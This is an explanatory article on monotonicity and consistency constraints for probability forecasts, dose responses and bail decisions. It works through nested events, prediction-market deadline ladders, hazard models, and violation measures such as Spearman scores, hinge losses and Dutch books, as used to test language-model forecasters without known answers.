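# Monotonicity constraints on forecasts, dosages and graded judgments

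## What a monotonicity constraint says and what a violation proves

A monotonicity constraint requires that an output never fall, or never rise, as a stated input increases. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a country will adopt the euro by 2030, they should give at least a 40% chance for 2035, because adoption by 2030 is also adoption by 2035. If 200 milligrams of a painkiller relieve a headache, 400 milligrams should ordinarily relieve it at least as well. A judge who refuses bail to a defendant with one previous conviction should not grant it to a defendant who differs only in having two.

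In each case an observer can catch a mistake without knowing the right answer. Nobody can tell today whether the country will join, but if a forecaster gives a 40% chance that it joins by 2030 and a 30% chance that it joins by 2035, at least one of those numbers is wrong. This makes monotonicity constraints useful wherever people rely on answers they could not produce or grade themselves. Much recent work applies them to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

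### Orders and comparable pairs

Applying a monotonicity constraint requires a ranking of the inputs. Any two different dates or doses can be ranked, but criminal records have several parts, so any sensible ranking of them leaves some pairs unranked. Such a ranking is called a *partial order*. Two inputs that it does rank form a *comparable pair*, and a tester can check their outputs against each other. A *violation* is a comparable pair whose outputs are in the wrong order.

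Dominance is the usual way to build a partial order from several inputs. *Monotonic classification* (Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2018) explains it with college students who each have 22 marks and a final grade. One student dominates another if the first student's marks are at least as high in every subject. In the example, student B's marks are no better than student A's in any subject, but B gets the higher final grade, which violates the constraint. If B had beaten A in one subject and trailed in the other 21, the two would have been incomparable, and no pair of final grades could have violated the constraint.

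An output is *non-decreasing* in an input if it never falls when the input rises, and *non-increasing* if it never rises. For example, Cano and colleagues expect house prices to rise with the number of rooms and fall with the pollution in the area. Both definitions are weak, meaning they allow ties. A *strict* constraint requires the output to change whenever the input does. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for strict increase, which is that the derivative of the output with respect to the input is positive everywhere. A strict constraint is usually too strong for a forecast. If a single referendum in 2029 will settle whether a country leaves a treaty, the chance that it votes to leave by 2030 equals the chance that it does so by 2035.

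Few real problems have a known direction for every input. A function is *partially monotone* if it is monotone in some inputs and unrestricted in the others. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) splits the inputs into two groups and requires the output to be monotone in one group when the other is held fixed. The paper uses data on criminal defendants, collected around the American risk-scoring system COMPAS, with 13 inputs, and treats 4 of them as monotone. Under its definition, two defendants are comparable only if they match on the other 9.

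### At least one wrong answer

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) generalizes the reasoning behind the euro example. The paper is concerned with models that might come to outperform every available human judge, so that nobody could mark their work. Let *x*₁, *x*₂, … be inputs, *y*₁, *y*₂, … the unknown true answers, and *f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), … the model's outputs. The tester looks for a relation *P* between inputs and a relation *Q* between answers such that, whenever *P* holds for the inputs, *Q* must hold for the true answers. For a non-decreasing constraint, *P* is "*x*₂ ranks at least as high as *x*₁" and *Q* is "*y*₂ is at least as large as *y*₁".

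If all the model's outputs are correct, they equal the true answers, which satisfy *Q* whenever *P* holds. So if *P* holds and the outputs break *Q*, at least one output is wrong, but the argument doesn't show which. In an example from Fluri and colleagues about the 2026 football World Cup, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament has to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model answers 30% for the group stage, the 30%, the 50%, or both may be wrong.

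A violation sets a minimum for the total error. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) check the order of models' forecasts on questions such as whether a coming Spider-Man film will score 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of a score of 95% or higher, but only a 60% chance of 90% or higher. Any film that reaches 95% also reaches 90%, so the correct probability for 90% must be at least as high as the one for 95%. The two forecasts must therefore be off by at least 20 percentage points in total, which means at least one is off by 10 points or more. The constraint can't show which one, because that depends on the film.

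*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each event has a single true probability, which nobody ever observes. On that assumption, two forecasts in the wrong order cannot both be correct. But the forecasting systems it studies answer each question separately, with a separate web search. A system that finds a new opinion poll while working on one question and misses it while working on another may return two figures that are each reasonable given what it found. The violation then proves only that no single probability distribution fits both figures, so anyone who wants to act on both has to revise at least one. Asking both questions in the same conversation largely rules out this explanation, and Filbry and colleagues test the questions both together and separately.

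### Testing without an answer key

The proof does not use a *label*, the machine-learning term for a known correct answer. The tester confirms *P* from the inputs and checks *Q* from the outputs, without looking up *y*. This matters because labels are often unavailable no matter how much money is spent. A forecast about 2035 has no label until 2035. A court that jails a defendant never finds out whether that person would have offended again if released, and even when the facts are known, people may disagree about what the court should have done.

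Software engineers had the same problem long before language models. A *test oracle* is a means of telling whether a program's output is correct, and many programs have no practical one. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running the program again on a related input and comparing the results. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. It is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest on a large map. But if every road runs in both directions, the shortest distance from *c* to *a* must equal the shortest distance from *a* to *c*. If the program reports that the best route passes through *b*, the distances from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a* must also add up to the total. In their example, a faulty program returns a distance of 34 from *c* to *a*. The error would go unnoticed on a large map, but running the return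 trip and the two separate legs exposes it.

Testers call such a required link between runs a metamorphic relation. *PSALM* (2025) describes metamorphic testing as checking relations across several runs instead of whether any one output is correct. The method can find faults even where an oracle exists. Fluri and colleagues describe their framework as an instance of it. Much of the earlier work they cite on machine-learning models tests *invariance*, which means that certain changes to the input, such as rewording a question, should not change the output. They also credit two earlier projects with testing monotonicity, one of them on legal data with simpler models than theirs.

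A monotonicity check can be used where an invariance check does not apply, as with forecasts for 2030 and 2035, which nobody expects to be equal. It is also easier to pass by guessing. Two random numbers are almost never equal, so an equality check nearly always catches a model that guesses, but they are in the right order half the time. One correctly ordered pair is therefore weak evidence, and a tester who wants to catch guessing needs many pairs, or long chains of inputs whose outputs must all be in order.

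### Where the order comes from

The framework takes for granted that *P* really does force *Q*. How safe that is depends on the source of the order.

Orderings that follow from logic and probability have no exceptions. A candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote has also won by at least 1%, as Yuan and colleagues observe. Events like these, each of which implies the next, are *nested events*. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, write the rule as *F*(*A*) ≤ *F*(*B*) whenever event *A* implies event *B*, where *F* is the forecaster's stated probability. The rule holds because the probability of *B* equals the probability of *A* plus the probability that *B* happens without *A*, which can't be negative. A forecaster who breaks this rule has made an error unless the two questions were not nested after all, perhaps because they named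 different official sources for the vote count, or the two forecasts relied on different evidence, as described above.

Other orders are regularities that people have learned from experience. Cano and colleagues call it rational to assume that a higher debt ratio never makes a company less likely to go bankrupt, and the expectation that more of a painkiller relieves more pain is similar. These orders can fail. An extra bedroom carved out of the living room may lower the price of a flat, and a drug may relieve no more pain above a certain dose. Often the regularity is true on average, and a model that predicts individual cases may be right to depart from it. When an output breaks such an order, either the output is mistaken or the case is an exception. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023), a study of why metamorphic relations fail, likewise treats a violation as a sign either of a fault in the program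 or of a relation that does not apply to the data at hand. A violation of such an order therefore doesn't prove an error, but it is a reason for someone who knows the subject to take a look.

A third kind of order rests on norms. Fluri and colleagues altered defendants' records by adding prior crimes, or by turning a misdemeanour into a felony, and checked whether a language model that had refused bail would now grant it. They call the altered records "objectively" worse. Most people would agree that nobody should win release by having committed an additional crime, but this is a disputable judgment about how bail ought to work. If the purpose of bail is to make sure that defendants return for trial, an extra past case in which the defendant attended every hearing is, if anything, a point in favour of release. The framework also assumes that a true answer exists but is unknown. For a bail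 decision, the norm has to supply that answer, so a critic who rejects the norm can accept that the two decisions conflict with it and deny that either is a mistake. The conflict is still a defect for a court that has committed itself to the norm.

Fluri and colleagues deliberately favour constraints that always hold, so that every violation they find is a real error, and they accept finding fewer errors. A tester can instead use orders that have exceptions, but then a person has to check whether each violation is a real error.

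### What a passed test leaves open

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question never violates a weak monotonicity constraint. The forecaster's probability that an event happens by 2035 is no lower than the probability that it happens by 2030, and the chance given for winning by at least 1% is no lower than the chance given for winning by at least 5%. The same is true of anyone who always gives the same answer, such as a judge who refuses bail to everybody. The 50% forecasts are still worthless, and their Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1 (lower is better), is always 0.25, the value that Paleka and colleagues take as the mark of random guessing.

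Strict constraints would catch the constant answer, but they would also count the correct forecasts in the referendum example as violations. Adding other rules of probability works better, though only some of them catch it. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything also passes their tests on reworded questions and on negations, where the chances that an event does and does not happen must add up to 100%. It fails when exactly one of three candidates will win, since the answers add up to 150%. It also fails on conditional questions. A forecaster who gives 50% to *A*, and 50% to *B* if *A* happens, must give 25% to both happening, but one who always answers 50% gives 50%.

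A forecaster who divides every correct probability by ten gives wrong forecasts but still keeps every comparable pair in order, and so passes the tests, which depend only on which of two numbers is larger. Chen and colleagues note the same asymmetry in earlier work on programs that check other programs, where a rejected output is definitely incorrect but an accepted one may still be incorrect.

Consistent answers can still be wrong, and the best recent figures on how often come from invariance tests. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers, along with variants that were, for instance, reworded, translated or had their answer options shuffled. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to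 every variant. The 60% figure does not carry over to monotonicity tests, which check whether an answer moves in the right direction, but a model with a settled false belief will probably apply it consistently there too. Consistency was still informative, since by their counts about 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with about 34% of the rest. Passing a consistency test is therefore a reason to trust a model somewhat more, but it does not show that any particular answer is correct.

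A monotonicity constraint does not restrict incomparable pairs. "Unemployment passes 5% by 2028" and "unemployment passes 6% by 2030" do not imply one another, so the constraint allows any two probabilities for them. With many inputs, most pairs are incomparable. If the inputs vary independently and never tie, two cases picked at random are comparable on *k* inputs with probability 2^(1−*k*). That is one half for two inputs, one in eight for four, and about one in two million for a student's 22 marks. Real marks tend to rise and fall together, so comparable students are much more common than that, but a tester may still wait a long time for comparable pairs to turn up in the data.

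Testers therefore make their own comparable pairs. Fluri and colleagues took real defendants and changed one feature of the record while leaving the demographic details alone, and Yuan and colleagues had a language model write chains of nested questions around each original one. These methods can produce as many pairs as testers need, but each pair consists of a case and an edited copy of it. Such edits don't establish how a robbery from twenty years ago compares with three thefts from last year, so a model can rank those two defendants either way without failing a test.

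## Which forecasts must rise or fall with the date or threshold

The rule for nested events rests on two axioms of probability: no probability is negative, and the probabilities of events that exclude each other add up. If event *A* implies event *B*, then

*P*(*B*) = *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B* without *A*) ≥ *P*(*A*).

The last term in the sum, the gap between the two forecasts, is also a forecast. Someone who gives a country a 40% chance of adopting the euro by the end of 2030 and a 55% chance by the end of 2035 implies a 15% chance that it does so between those dates. If they instead give 30% for 2035, they imply a chance of minus 10%, which is impossible.

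### Deadlines, thresholds and tournament stages

Polymarket is a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay one dollar if a stated event happens, so a contract's price can be read as a probability. It often lists one question with many deadlines. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) collected 338 of these sets of contracts, which they call deadline ladders. One ladder concerned an American strike on Iran. On 21 February 2026, a week before the strike, the contract for a strike by 28 February traded at 0.20, the one for 31 March at 0.63 and the one for 31 December at 0.75. The first price gives a 20% chance of a strike by the end of February, and subtracting each price from the next gives 43% for March and 12% for April to December. That leaves 25% for no strike by the end of the year.

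A full set of deadlines therefore forms a *cumulative distribution*, a function that gives the probability that the event has happened by each date. Unlike the usual textbook examples, it need not reach 100%, because the event may never happen. Fan and his co-authors divide each price by the price for the last deadline to separate when the event happens from whether it happens. If a strike came by December, the chance that it came by 28 February was 0.20/0.75, or about 27%.

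Market prices are rarely lower for a later deadline than for an earlier one. In 12,573 daily readings of 282 ladders, a later deadline was priced more than 0.02 below an earlier one only 0.6% of the time. Traders have a motive to correct such errors, since they can bet on a reversed pair with no risk of loss. Prices often differ widely between deadlines. For 72 geopolitical events with several open deadlines, the median price one day before the first news report was 0.43 for the nearest deadline and 0.72 for the farthest.

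The direction for a threshold depends on the wording. The probability that a candidate wins by *at least* some margin must not rise as the margin grows, while the probability that inflation is *at most* some figure must not fall as the figure grows. A question can also have both a date and a threshold. If unemployment passes 6% by 2028, it has also passed 5% by 2028 and 6% by 2030, so the probability of the first event must not exceed that of either of the others.

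Some pairs of questions look nested but aren't. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes questions on whether a chess player's world ranking will be at least as high in one to three months as it is now, and others on whether a player's rating will be at least 1% higher. A player whose rating rises by 1% would normally keep their ranking, but a rival may gain even more and overtake them. The rating event therefore doesn't imply the ranking event, even though it is much rarer (none of the 10 rating questions came true, compared with 4 of the 5 ranking questions).

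The same mistake is possible with tournament stages. A football team's forecast chances must not rise from surviving the group stage to reaching the final to winning the World Cup. But a team can win the cup without winning its group, because the runner-up also advances. A forecaster can therefore, without contradiction, give a team a better chance of winning the cup than of winning a group that contains a strong rival.

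### Wordings that look alike

In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), forecasters give eight probabilities for each question drawn from a dataset, differing only in the date, from 7 days to ten years ahead. Whether the eight must be in order depends on the wording of the question. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) prints several questions from the benchmark. One is about whether a vaccine for *Fusobacterium* infection will exist by a given date, and its probability must not fall as the date moves later. Another is about whether a 90-day average of an interest rate will "have increased by" 15 December compared with its value on 8 December. This question compares the average on two dates, despite the word "by". The probability may be lower for a later date, because the average can be up on 15 December and down again in January.

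| Wording | Example | As *T* moves later, the probability |
|---|---|---|
| By time *T* | A company goes bankrupt by the end of year *T* | must not fall |
| Surviving to time *T* | A company avoids bankruptcy through year *T* | must not rise |
| In year *T* | A company goes bankrupt in year *T* | may go either way |
| True at time *T*, for a state that can reverse | A company's share price is above 100 dollars at the end of year *T* | may go either way |

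The difference is whether a question asks about some moment in a period or the whole period. Engineers who write formal requirements for software use separate symbols for the two. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) defines the second kind by requiring a statement to be true at every recorded moment between two given times. A longer period gives an event more chances to happen and a state more chances to end. A company either goes bankrupt by the end of 2030 or avoids bankruptcy through that date, so the probabilities for the deadline question and the matching survival question add up to 100%.

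The years 2030 and 2031 do not overlap, so the probability of a bankruptcy in 2030 can be higher or lower than the probability of one in 2031. The same holds for forecasts of a share price on two separate days. But differently worded forecasts about a reversible state can still constrain each other. If unemployment stays above 4% from now through December 2030, it is above 4% in December 2030, and if it is above 4% in December 2030, it has been above 4% at some point by the end of that month. Each of these three claims must therefore be at least as probable as the one before it.

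Which rule applies can depend on a single word. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* includes several questions on whether a swimmer will "still hold" a world record. If "still" means without interruption, these are survival questions. If a swimmer who loses the record and later regains it also counts, they are questions about a reversible state, and the probability can be higher for a later date.

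A practical test is to ask which answer can become certain before the date arrives. A deadline question can resolve early only to yes, and a survival question only to no. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, use this asymmetry to criticise tests on past questions. Their example is a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A forecaster who knows in 2025 that the answer is already available can deduce that it is no. Paleka and colleagues also find that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset behind *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) had resolved early in this way, so their answers could be deduced.

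Deadline questions are also nested only if they share a start date, so that the shorter period lies inside the longer one. A tester who asks in October whether a minister will resign "before January", and in November whether one will resign "before February", may mean resignations after the day of asking. An October resignation would count for the first question but not the second, so the question with the later deadline can have the lower probability. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that question writers replace "before" a date with "between" a start date and an end date.

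### Quantities that move only one way

The same reasoning applies to forecasts of numbers. Fluri and colleagues asked language models 50 questions about sports records, the number of people who have achieved a feat and the total number of times something has happened, posing each for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. For example, they asked for the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year, which can only grow, and the men's 100-metre record time, which can only fall.

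These orders also come from nested events. If at least 10,000 people have climbed Everest by 2030, at least 10,000 have done so by 2035, and the same is true for any other number, so neither the median nor the average forecast may fall as the date gets later. The most likely value can fall, however. Suppose the number of people who have completed some rare feat by 2030 is 5 with a probability of 40%, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 with a probability of 15% each. If every lower count rises to 4 by 2035 and a count of 5 stays at 5, the most likely value becomes 4, with a probability of 60%, although the count never falls. Fluri and colleagues asked for a "single best numerical estimate", which doesn't specify whether a model should report the median, the average or the most likely value. But cases like this are contrived, and a forecast of fewer Everest climbers by 2040 than by 2036 is almost certainly a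 mistake.

The number of new medicines that the American drug regulator approves by 2036 is a running total, so it can't be lower than the total by 2035, but the number it approves in 2036 may be lower than in 2035.

Corrections can reverse even a true running total or record. A historian may find that some climbers stopped short of the summit, which lowers the count of successful climbs. If officials annul a sprinter's record after a failed drug test, the official record time goes back up. Statistical agencies also revise their figures. Karger and colleagues use the latest available data to resolve their dataset questions, so an answer can change after its date has passed. If the counts for 2030 and 2035 come from the same edition of the data, the later count still can't be lower, because the events counted up to 2030 are a subset of those counted up to 2035. It can be lower if the 2030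 figure comes from an old edition and the 2035 figure from a revised one. A careful question therefore states whether later corrections count.

Changed resolution criteria cause the same problem. If the 2030 question counts a signed treaty as adopting the euro and the 2035 question requires coins in circulation, the events are no longer nested. On Polymarket, each contract has its own written rule, and holders of a digital token vote on disputed outcomes, so two contracts from one ladder could resolve inconsistently. This seems to be rare. Fan and colleagues gave each event a single date, worked out from it how every deadline should have resolved, and matched the platform's decision in 98% of the markets.

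### A constant monthly chance

Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening in each month, as long as it has not happened already. The chance of getting through one month without it is 0.97, and the chance of getting through *n* months is 0.97 multiplied by itself *n* times. This gives

*P*(by month *n*) = 1 − 0.97ⁿ.

The event has a 30.6% chance of happening within 12 months and a 51.9% chance within 24. The probability rises with the deadline, as it must, but it does not double when the time doubles, because the second year only matters if the event did not happen in the first. The survival probability, the chance that the event has not yet happened, falls from 69.4% at 12 months to 48.1% at 24. The chance that the event happens in a given year also falls, from 30.6% in the first year to 21.2% in the second and 14.7% in the third, but other models need not show this decline. A rocket that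 needs three years of construction, for example, might be most likely to launch in the fourth year.

The *hazard* is the chance that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened already. Fan and colleagues assume a constant daily hazard between neighbouring deadlines to estimate probabilities for the dates in between. Prices on 21 February implied a 20% chance of a strike on Iran by the end of February and a 63% chance by the end of March. Under that assumption, the chance of a strike by 15 March was about 45%.

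They also used a constant hazard to measure how much information about timing market prices contain. For each ladder, they took the market's probability that the event would happen by the last deadline and spread it over the remaining days with the same daily chance. Compared with this rule, the actual prices reduced the timing part of the forecasting error by only 9%, with an uncertainty interval from −7% to 26%, so the true improvement may be zero. A constant hazard is therefore a reasonable starting point for unscheduled events such as military strikes, but a poor one for a referendum or a central bank rate decision, where nearly all the probability falls on a known day.

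### Changing the deadline and letting time pass

Under the nested-event rule, forecasts made on the same day can't give an event a lower probability by a later deadline than by an earlier one. The rule doesn't apply when a forecaster keeps the deadline fixed and revises the forecast as days pass. With a constant 3% hazard, for example, the probability is higher for later deadlines, but the forecast for a fixed deadline falls as time passes without the event.

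| When the forecast is made | Event by month 12 | Event by month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30.6% | 51.9% |
| After six months without the event | 16.7% | 42.2% |

Each row compares forecasts made on the same day for two deadlines, and the probability must not be lower for the later one. Each column follows one deadline over time. After six months without the event, only six remain before the original 12-month deadline, so its probability has dropped from 30.6% to 16.7%. Nothing about the event has changed, so a new forecast for the next 12 months would again be 30.6%.

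The drop does not mean that the first forecast was too high. At the start, the event had a 16.7% chance of happening in the first six months, which would have raised the forecast to 100%, and an 83.3% chance of not happening by then, which lowers it to 16.7%. The average of these two later forecasts, weighted by their chances, is the original 30.6%.

The direction of this drop does not depend on a constant hazard. Let *F*(*s*) and *F*(*T*) be the probabilities, judged today, that the event happens by an earlier date *s* and by the deadline *T*. If *s* arrives without the event and the forecaster learns nothing else, the new probability for the deadline is

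(*F*(*T*) − *F*(*s*)) / (1 − *F*(*s*)),

which is never higher than *F*(*T*). But forecasters usually do learn something else. If troops mobilise or talks collapse, the forecast may rise even though less time is left.

The contract for a strike on Iran by 28 February traded near 0.6 on 30 January, at 0.20 on 21 February and at 0.07 the day before the strike. A constant daily chance of about 3% would take a forecast from 60% to about 20% and then to roughly 5% on those dates, so the passage of time alone could explain most of the fall. The strike happened on the last possible day, and the contract paid out. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* reports crowd forecasts that moved in both directions. Between the first and last of three readings, the crowd's probability that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase would file for bankruptcy in 2022 fell from 8.0% to 7.2%, while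 its probability that AI doctors would replace human doctors by the end of 2023 rose from 7.3% to 10.2%. Neither event happened, but both series are consistent with the rule.

A tester who mixes up the two comparisons will report errors that do not exist. On 14 January the contract for a strike by 31 January reached 0.78, and on 30 January the contract for a strike by 28 February traded near 0.6. The later deadline has the lower probability, but traders set the second price sixteen days later, knowing what had and had not happened since the first. Two forecasts are comparable only if they rest on the same information, so in practice they have to be collected at the same time.

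### How little the rule excludes

A forecaster who gives 30.6% for 12 months and 30.7% for 24 months passes the test. Under the constant 3% hazard, the second number would be 51.9%. The pair implies that if the event does not happen in the first year, its chance of happening in the second is only about 0.14%, compared with 30.6% in the first. Something would have to make the event almost impossible after month 12. The nested-event rule does not rule out this pair because it allows any second number from 30.6% to 100%. Yuan and colleagues also note that the order of two nested forecasts "only weakly constrains" them.

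This weakness matters because people tend to give much the same probability for short and long time frames. On ForecastBench, a forecaster could give a new vaccine a 1% chance at all eight dates, from next week to ten years from now, without violating the order. That may be sensible for next week, since none of the 20 vaccine questions described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* came true within one to three months. Over ten years, it is far too low for most diseases with active vaccine programmes.

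Logic alone sets no stricter lower limit, because the pair would be sensible if a single referendum in month 11 were almost certain to settle the matter. To rule the pair out, a tester needs to know something about the event. If the hazard never falls over time, an event that hasn't happened in the first year is at least as likely to happen in the second as it was in the first. The chance that it happens in neither year is then at most 0.694 × 0.694, or about 48%, so the 24-month forecast must be at least about 52%. If the hazard never rises, that figure is the maximum. Either assumption makes the test much stronger, but either may be wrong, so a forecast that fails the stronger test may still be right if the hazard changes in a way the assumption excludes.

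## Measuring how badly a series of answers breaks the order

A forecaster who gives 40% for one deadline and 39% for a later one breaks the same rule as a forecaster who gives 90% and then 10%, but the second mistake is much more serious. Comparing forecasters therefore requires a measure of how badly a series of answers breaks the order. Researchers use several such measures, which can rank the same two forecasters differently.

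### Counting pairs, correlating ranks and averaging drops

Suppose a forecaster gives a country a 10%, 20%, 40%, 30% and 50% chance of adopting the euro by the end of 2028, 2030, 2032, 2034 and 2036. The only mistake is the drop from 40% to 30%.

The simplest measure is the share of comparable pairs in the wrong order. Five dates form ten pairs, and only one pair is reversed, so the share is 10%.

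Fluri and colleagues use *Spearman's rank correlation*, written ρ, which compares the ranking of the forecasts with the ranking of the dates. It is 1 when the two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The ranks of the five forecasts, from lowest to highest, are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, while the dates have ranks 1 to 5. Two forecasts are each one rank out of place, so the squared differences add up to 2. With *n* forecasts and no ties,

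ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

which here gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Fluri and colleagues turn this into a violation score of (1 − ρ)/2, which runs from 0 for perfect order to 1 for complete reversal. The euro series scores 0.05.

Yuan and colleagues average the drops between neighbouring forecasts and count every rise as zero. Machine-learning researchers call this a *hinge* measure, and Yuan and colleagues also use it as a penalty in training. The euro series has four steps and one drop of 0.10, so its mean hinge violation is 0.025.

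| Forecasts for five dates (%) | Wrong pairs | Spearman violation | Mean hinge violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 40, 30, 50 | 1 of 10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 10, 20, 40, 39, 50 | 1 of 10 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 5, 50, 10, 55, 60 | 1 of 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 20 | 0 of 10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0 of 10 | undefined | 0 |

The top three rows have the same pair count and Spearman score, although their drops are 10, 1 and 40 points, because neither measure depends on the size of a drop.

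Fluri and colleagues call a violation "strong" if its score is above 0.2, meaning ρ is below 0.6. Swapping two neighbouring values gives a score far below that threshold. The series 10%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 50% scores exactly 0.2, so it doesn't count as a strong violation either, although the forecasts fall twice in a row. A forecaster who put five different numbers in random order would stay within the threshold in 21 of the 120 possible orders, or 17.5% of the time, and only one of those 21 orders is correct. The share of strong violations is therefore a lower bound on the share of series that contain an error.

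Spearman's correlation also has trouble with ties, which a weak constraint allows. The series in the fifth row of the table never falls, but its score is three times that of the euro series, because ρ reaches 1 only if the forecasts rise at every step. No series of five forecasts that obeys the constraint scores higher than this one, so none counts as a strong violation. A model that expects the 100-metre record to stand until 2040 should give the same time for every year, but the formula for ties then divides zero by zero. A tester has to score such series as zero by hand.

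One advantage of ranks is that they can be used across questions with different units, whereas a hinge measure needs a common scale, such as probability. Fluri and colleagues ask for answers in seconds, climbers and new medicines, and a rise of 0.02 seconds in a sprint record cannot be averaged with a fall of 200 in the number of climbers.

Even on that scale, the mean hinge violation can be misleading. It is 0.10 both for a series with one 40-point drop and for a series in completely reversed order, because only drops between neighbouring answers count. It also depends on which dates the tester picks. If the forecaster in the euro example also gave 35% for 2033 and forecasts in the right order for the other odd years, the total drop would still be 0.10, but it would be averaged over eight steps instead of four. The score would halve, although the forecasts for 2032 and 2034 would be just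 as far out of order.

### A certain loss

Another measure is how much money someone could make from the inconsistency. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an army will hold at least 70% of a disputed region at the end of the year, and an 80% chance that it will hold at least 75%. The second probability should be no higher than the first, because an army that holds at least 75% of the region also holds at least 70%.

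A wide contract might pay 1 dollar if the army holds at least 70% of the region, and a narrow contract might pay 1 dollar if it holds at least 75%. Filbry and colleagues describe the usual assumption that someone who gives an event a probability *q* should be willing to buy its contract for up to *q* and sell it for *q* or more. A bettor can therefore sell the forecaster the narrow contract for 0.80 and buy the wide one for 0.60, gaining 0.20 before the outcome is known.

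| Share of the region held | Wide contract pays the bettor | Narrow contract costs the bettor | Bettor's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| At least 70% but below 75% | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| At least 75% | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The bettor makes at least 0.20 in every case, and the forecaster loses the same amount. A set of bets like this, at the forecaster's own stated probabilities, is a *Dutch book*. The guaranteed loss expresses the inconsistency as a number, even if the forecaster never bets. For a single pair with one contract of each kind, it equals the size of the drop.

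The same idea works for a whole set of forecasts. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) relies on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which says that forecasts for a finite set of events fit some probability distribution if and only if no Dutch book against them exists. The paper measures inconsistency by the bettor's guaranteed profit, which can be calculated without knowing how the questions turn out. It finds that language models' forecasts are often inconsistent, and often by a sizable amount.

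The theorem adds no new requirement for a chain of deadlines, since any set of probabilities that never falls from one deadline to the next fits some distribution. It matters once a tester adds other kinds of questions. The earlier forecasts of 40% for adopting the euro by the end of 2030 and 55% by the end of 2035 leave 15% for the years in between. If the forecaster gives 25% for those years instead, the two deadlines are still in order, but the three forecasts are inconsistent. A bettor can sell the contracts for 2030 and for the years in between, collecting 0.65, and buy the contract for 2035 at 0.55. The 2035 contract pays the bettor exactly what the bettor owes on the other two, so the 0.10 profit is certain.

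A bettor who doubles every stake doubles the profit, so the measure needs a limit on stakes. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces this kind of standardised loss to work by Schervish and colleagues. It also credits De Bona and Finger (2015) with showing that measures based on guaranteed losses coincide with measures based on the distance between the forecasts and the nearest consistent set. For example, with at most one contract per event, the bettor's best guaranteed profit equals the smallest total change that would make the forecasts consistent. In the army example, that is 20 percentage points, however the forecaster divides the change between the two forecasts.

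This measure distinguishes the two series that had the same mean hinge violation. If the forecasts are 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a bettor can sell the contracts for the two earliest dates and buy those for the two latest, for a guaranteed profit of 0.60. The series with one 40-point drop yields only 0.40. The profit of 0.60 matches the total change of 60 points needed to put the first series in order, for instance by moving every forecast to 30%.

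### Prices that move with each trade

Paleka and colleagues limit the bettor's profit without capping the stakes. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of a *market maker*, a trader who always offers to buy and sell, and who changes the price in response to each trade. Their *arbitrage metric* is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee against this market maker.

Under the market maker's logarithmic rule, a bettor who moves the price of a contract from *a* to *b* gains log *b* − log *a* dollars if the event happens and log(1 − *b*) − log(1 − *a*) dollars if it doesn't, where log is the natural logarithm. A bettor who pushes a price from 0.60 to 1 can gain at most about $0.51, so the profit no longer grows without limit.

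In the army example, the bettor's best strategy is to move both prices to 0.71, which lowers the narrow contract from 0.80 and raises the wide one from 0.60. The bettor then makes 0.049 if the army holds at least 75% of the region or less than 70%, and 0.54 if it holds a share in between. The guaranteed profit is therefore 0.049.

If the forecaster gives *p* to the narrower event and *q* to the wider one, and *p* is larger than *q*, the guaranteed profit is

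−2 log(√(*pq*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))).

Paleka and colleagues derive this formula for two wordings of the same question, which should get equal probabilities, and compute the profit for nested events numerically. The formula also holds for nested events when the narrower one is given the higher probability. For two wordings of one question, either both events happen or neither does. Nested events add a third outcome, in which only the wider one happens. That outcome is always the most profitable for the bettor, who has raised the price of the wider event and lowered the price of the narrower one, so it never affects the guaranteed minimum profit.

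A pair fails the test if the metric is 0.01 or more. Paleka and colleagues chose this level to match the error of a forecaster who gives two mutually exclusive outcomes, such as a Republican and a Democratic president, a combined probability of 110%. For nested events near the middle of the scale, it corresponds to a drop of about 10 percentage points. The drop from 40% to 30% in the euro series scores 0.011 and just fails, although the whole series passes under the Spearman threshold.

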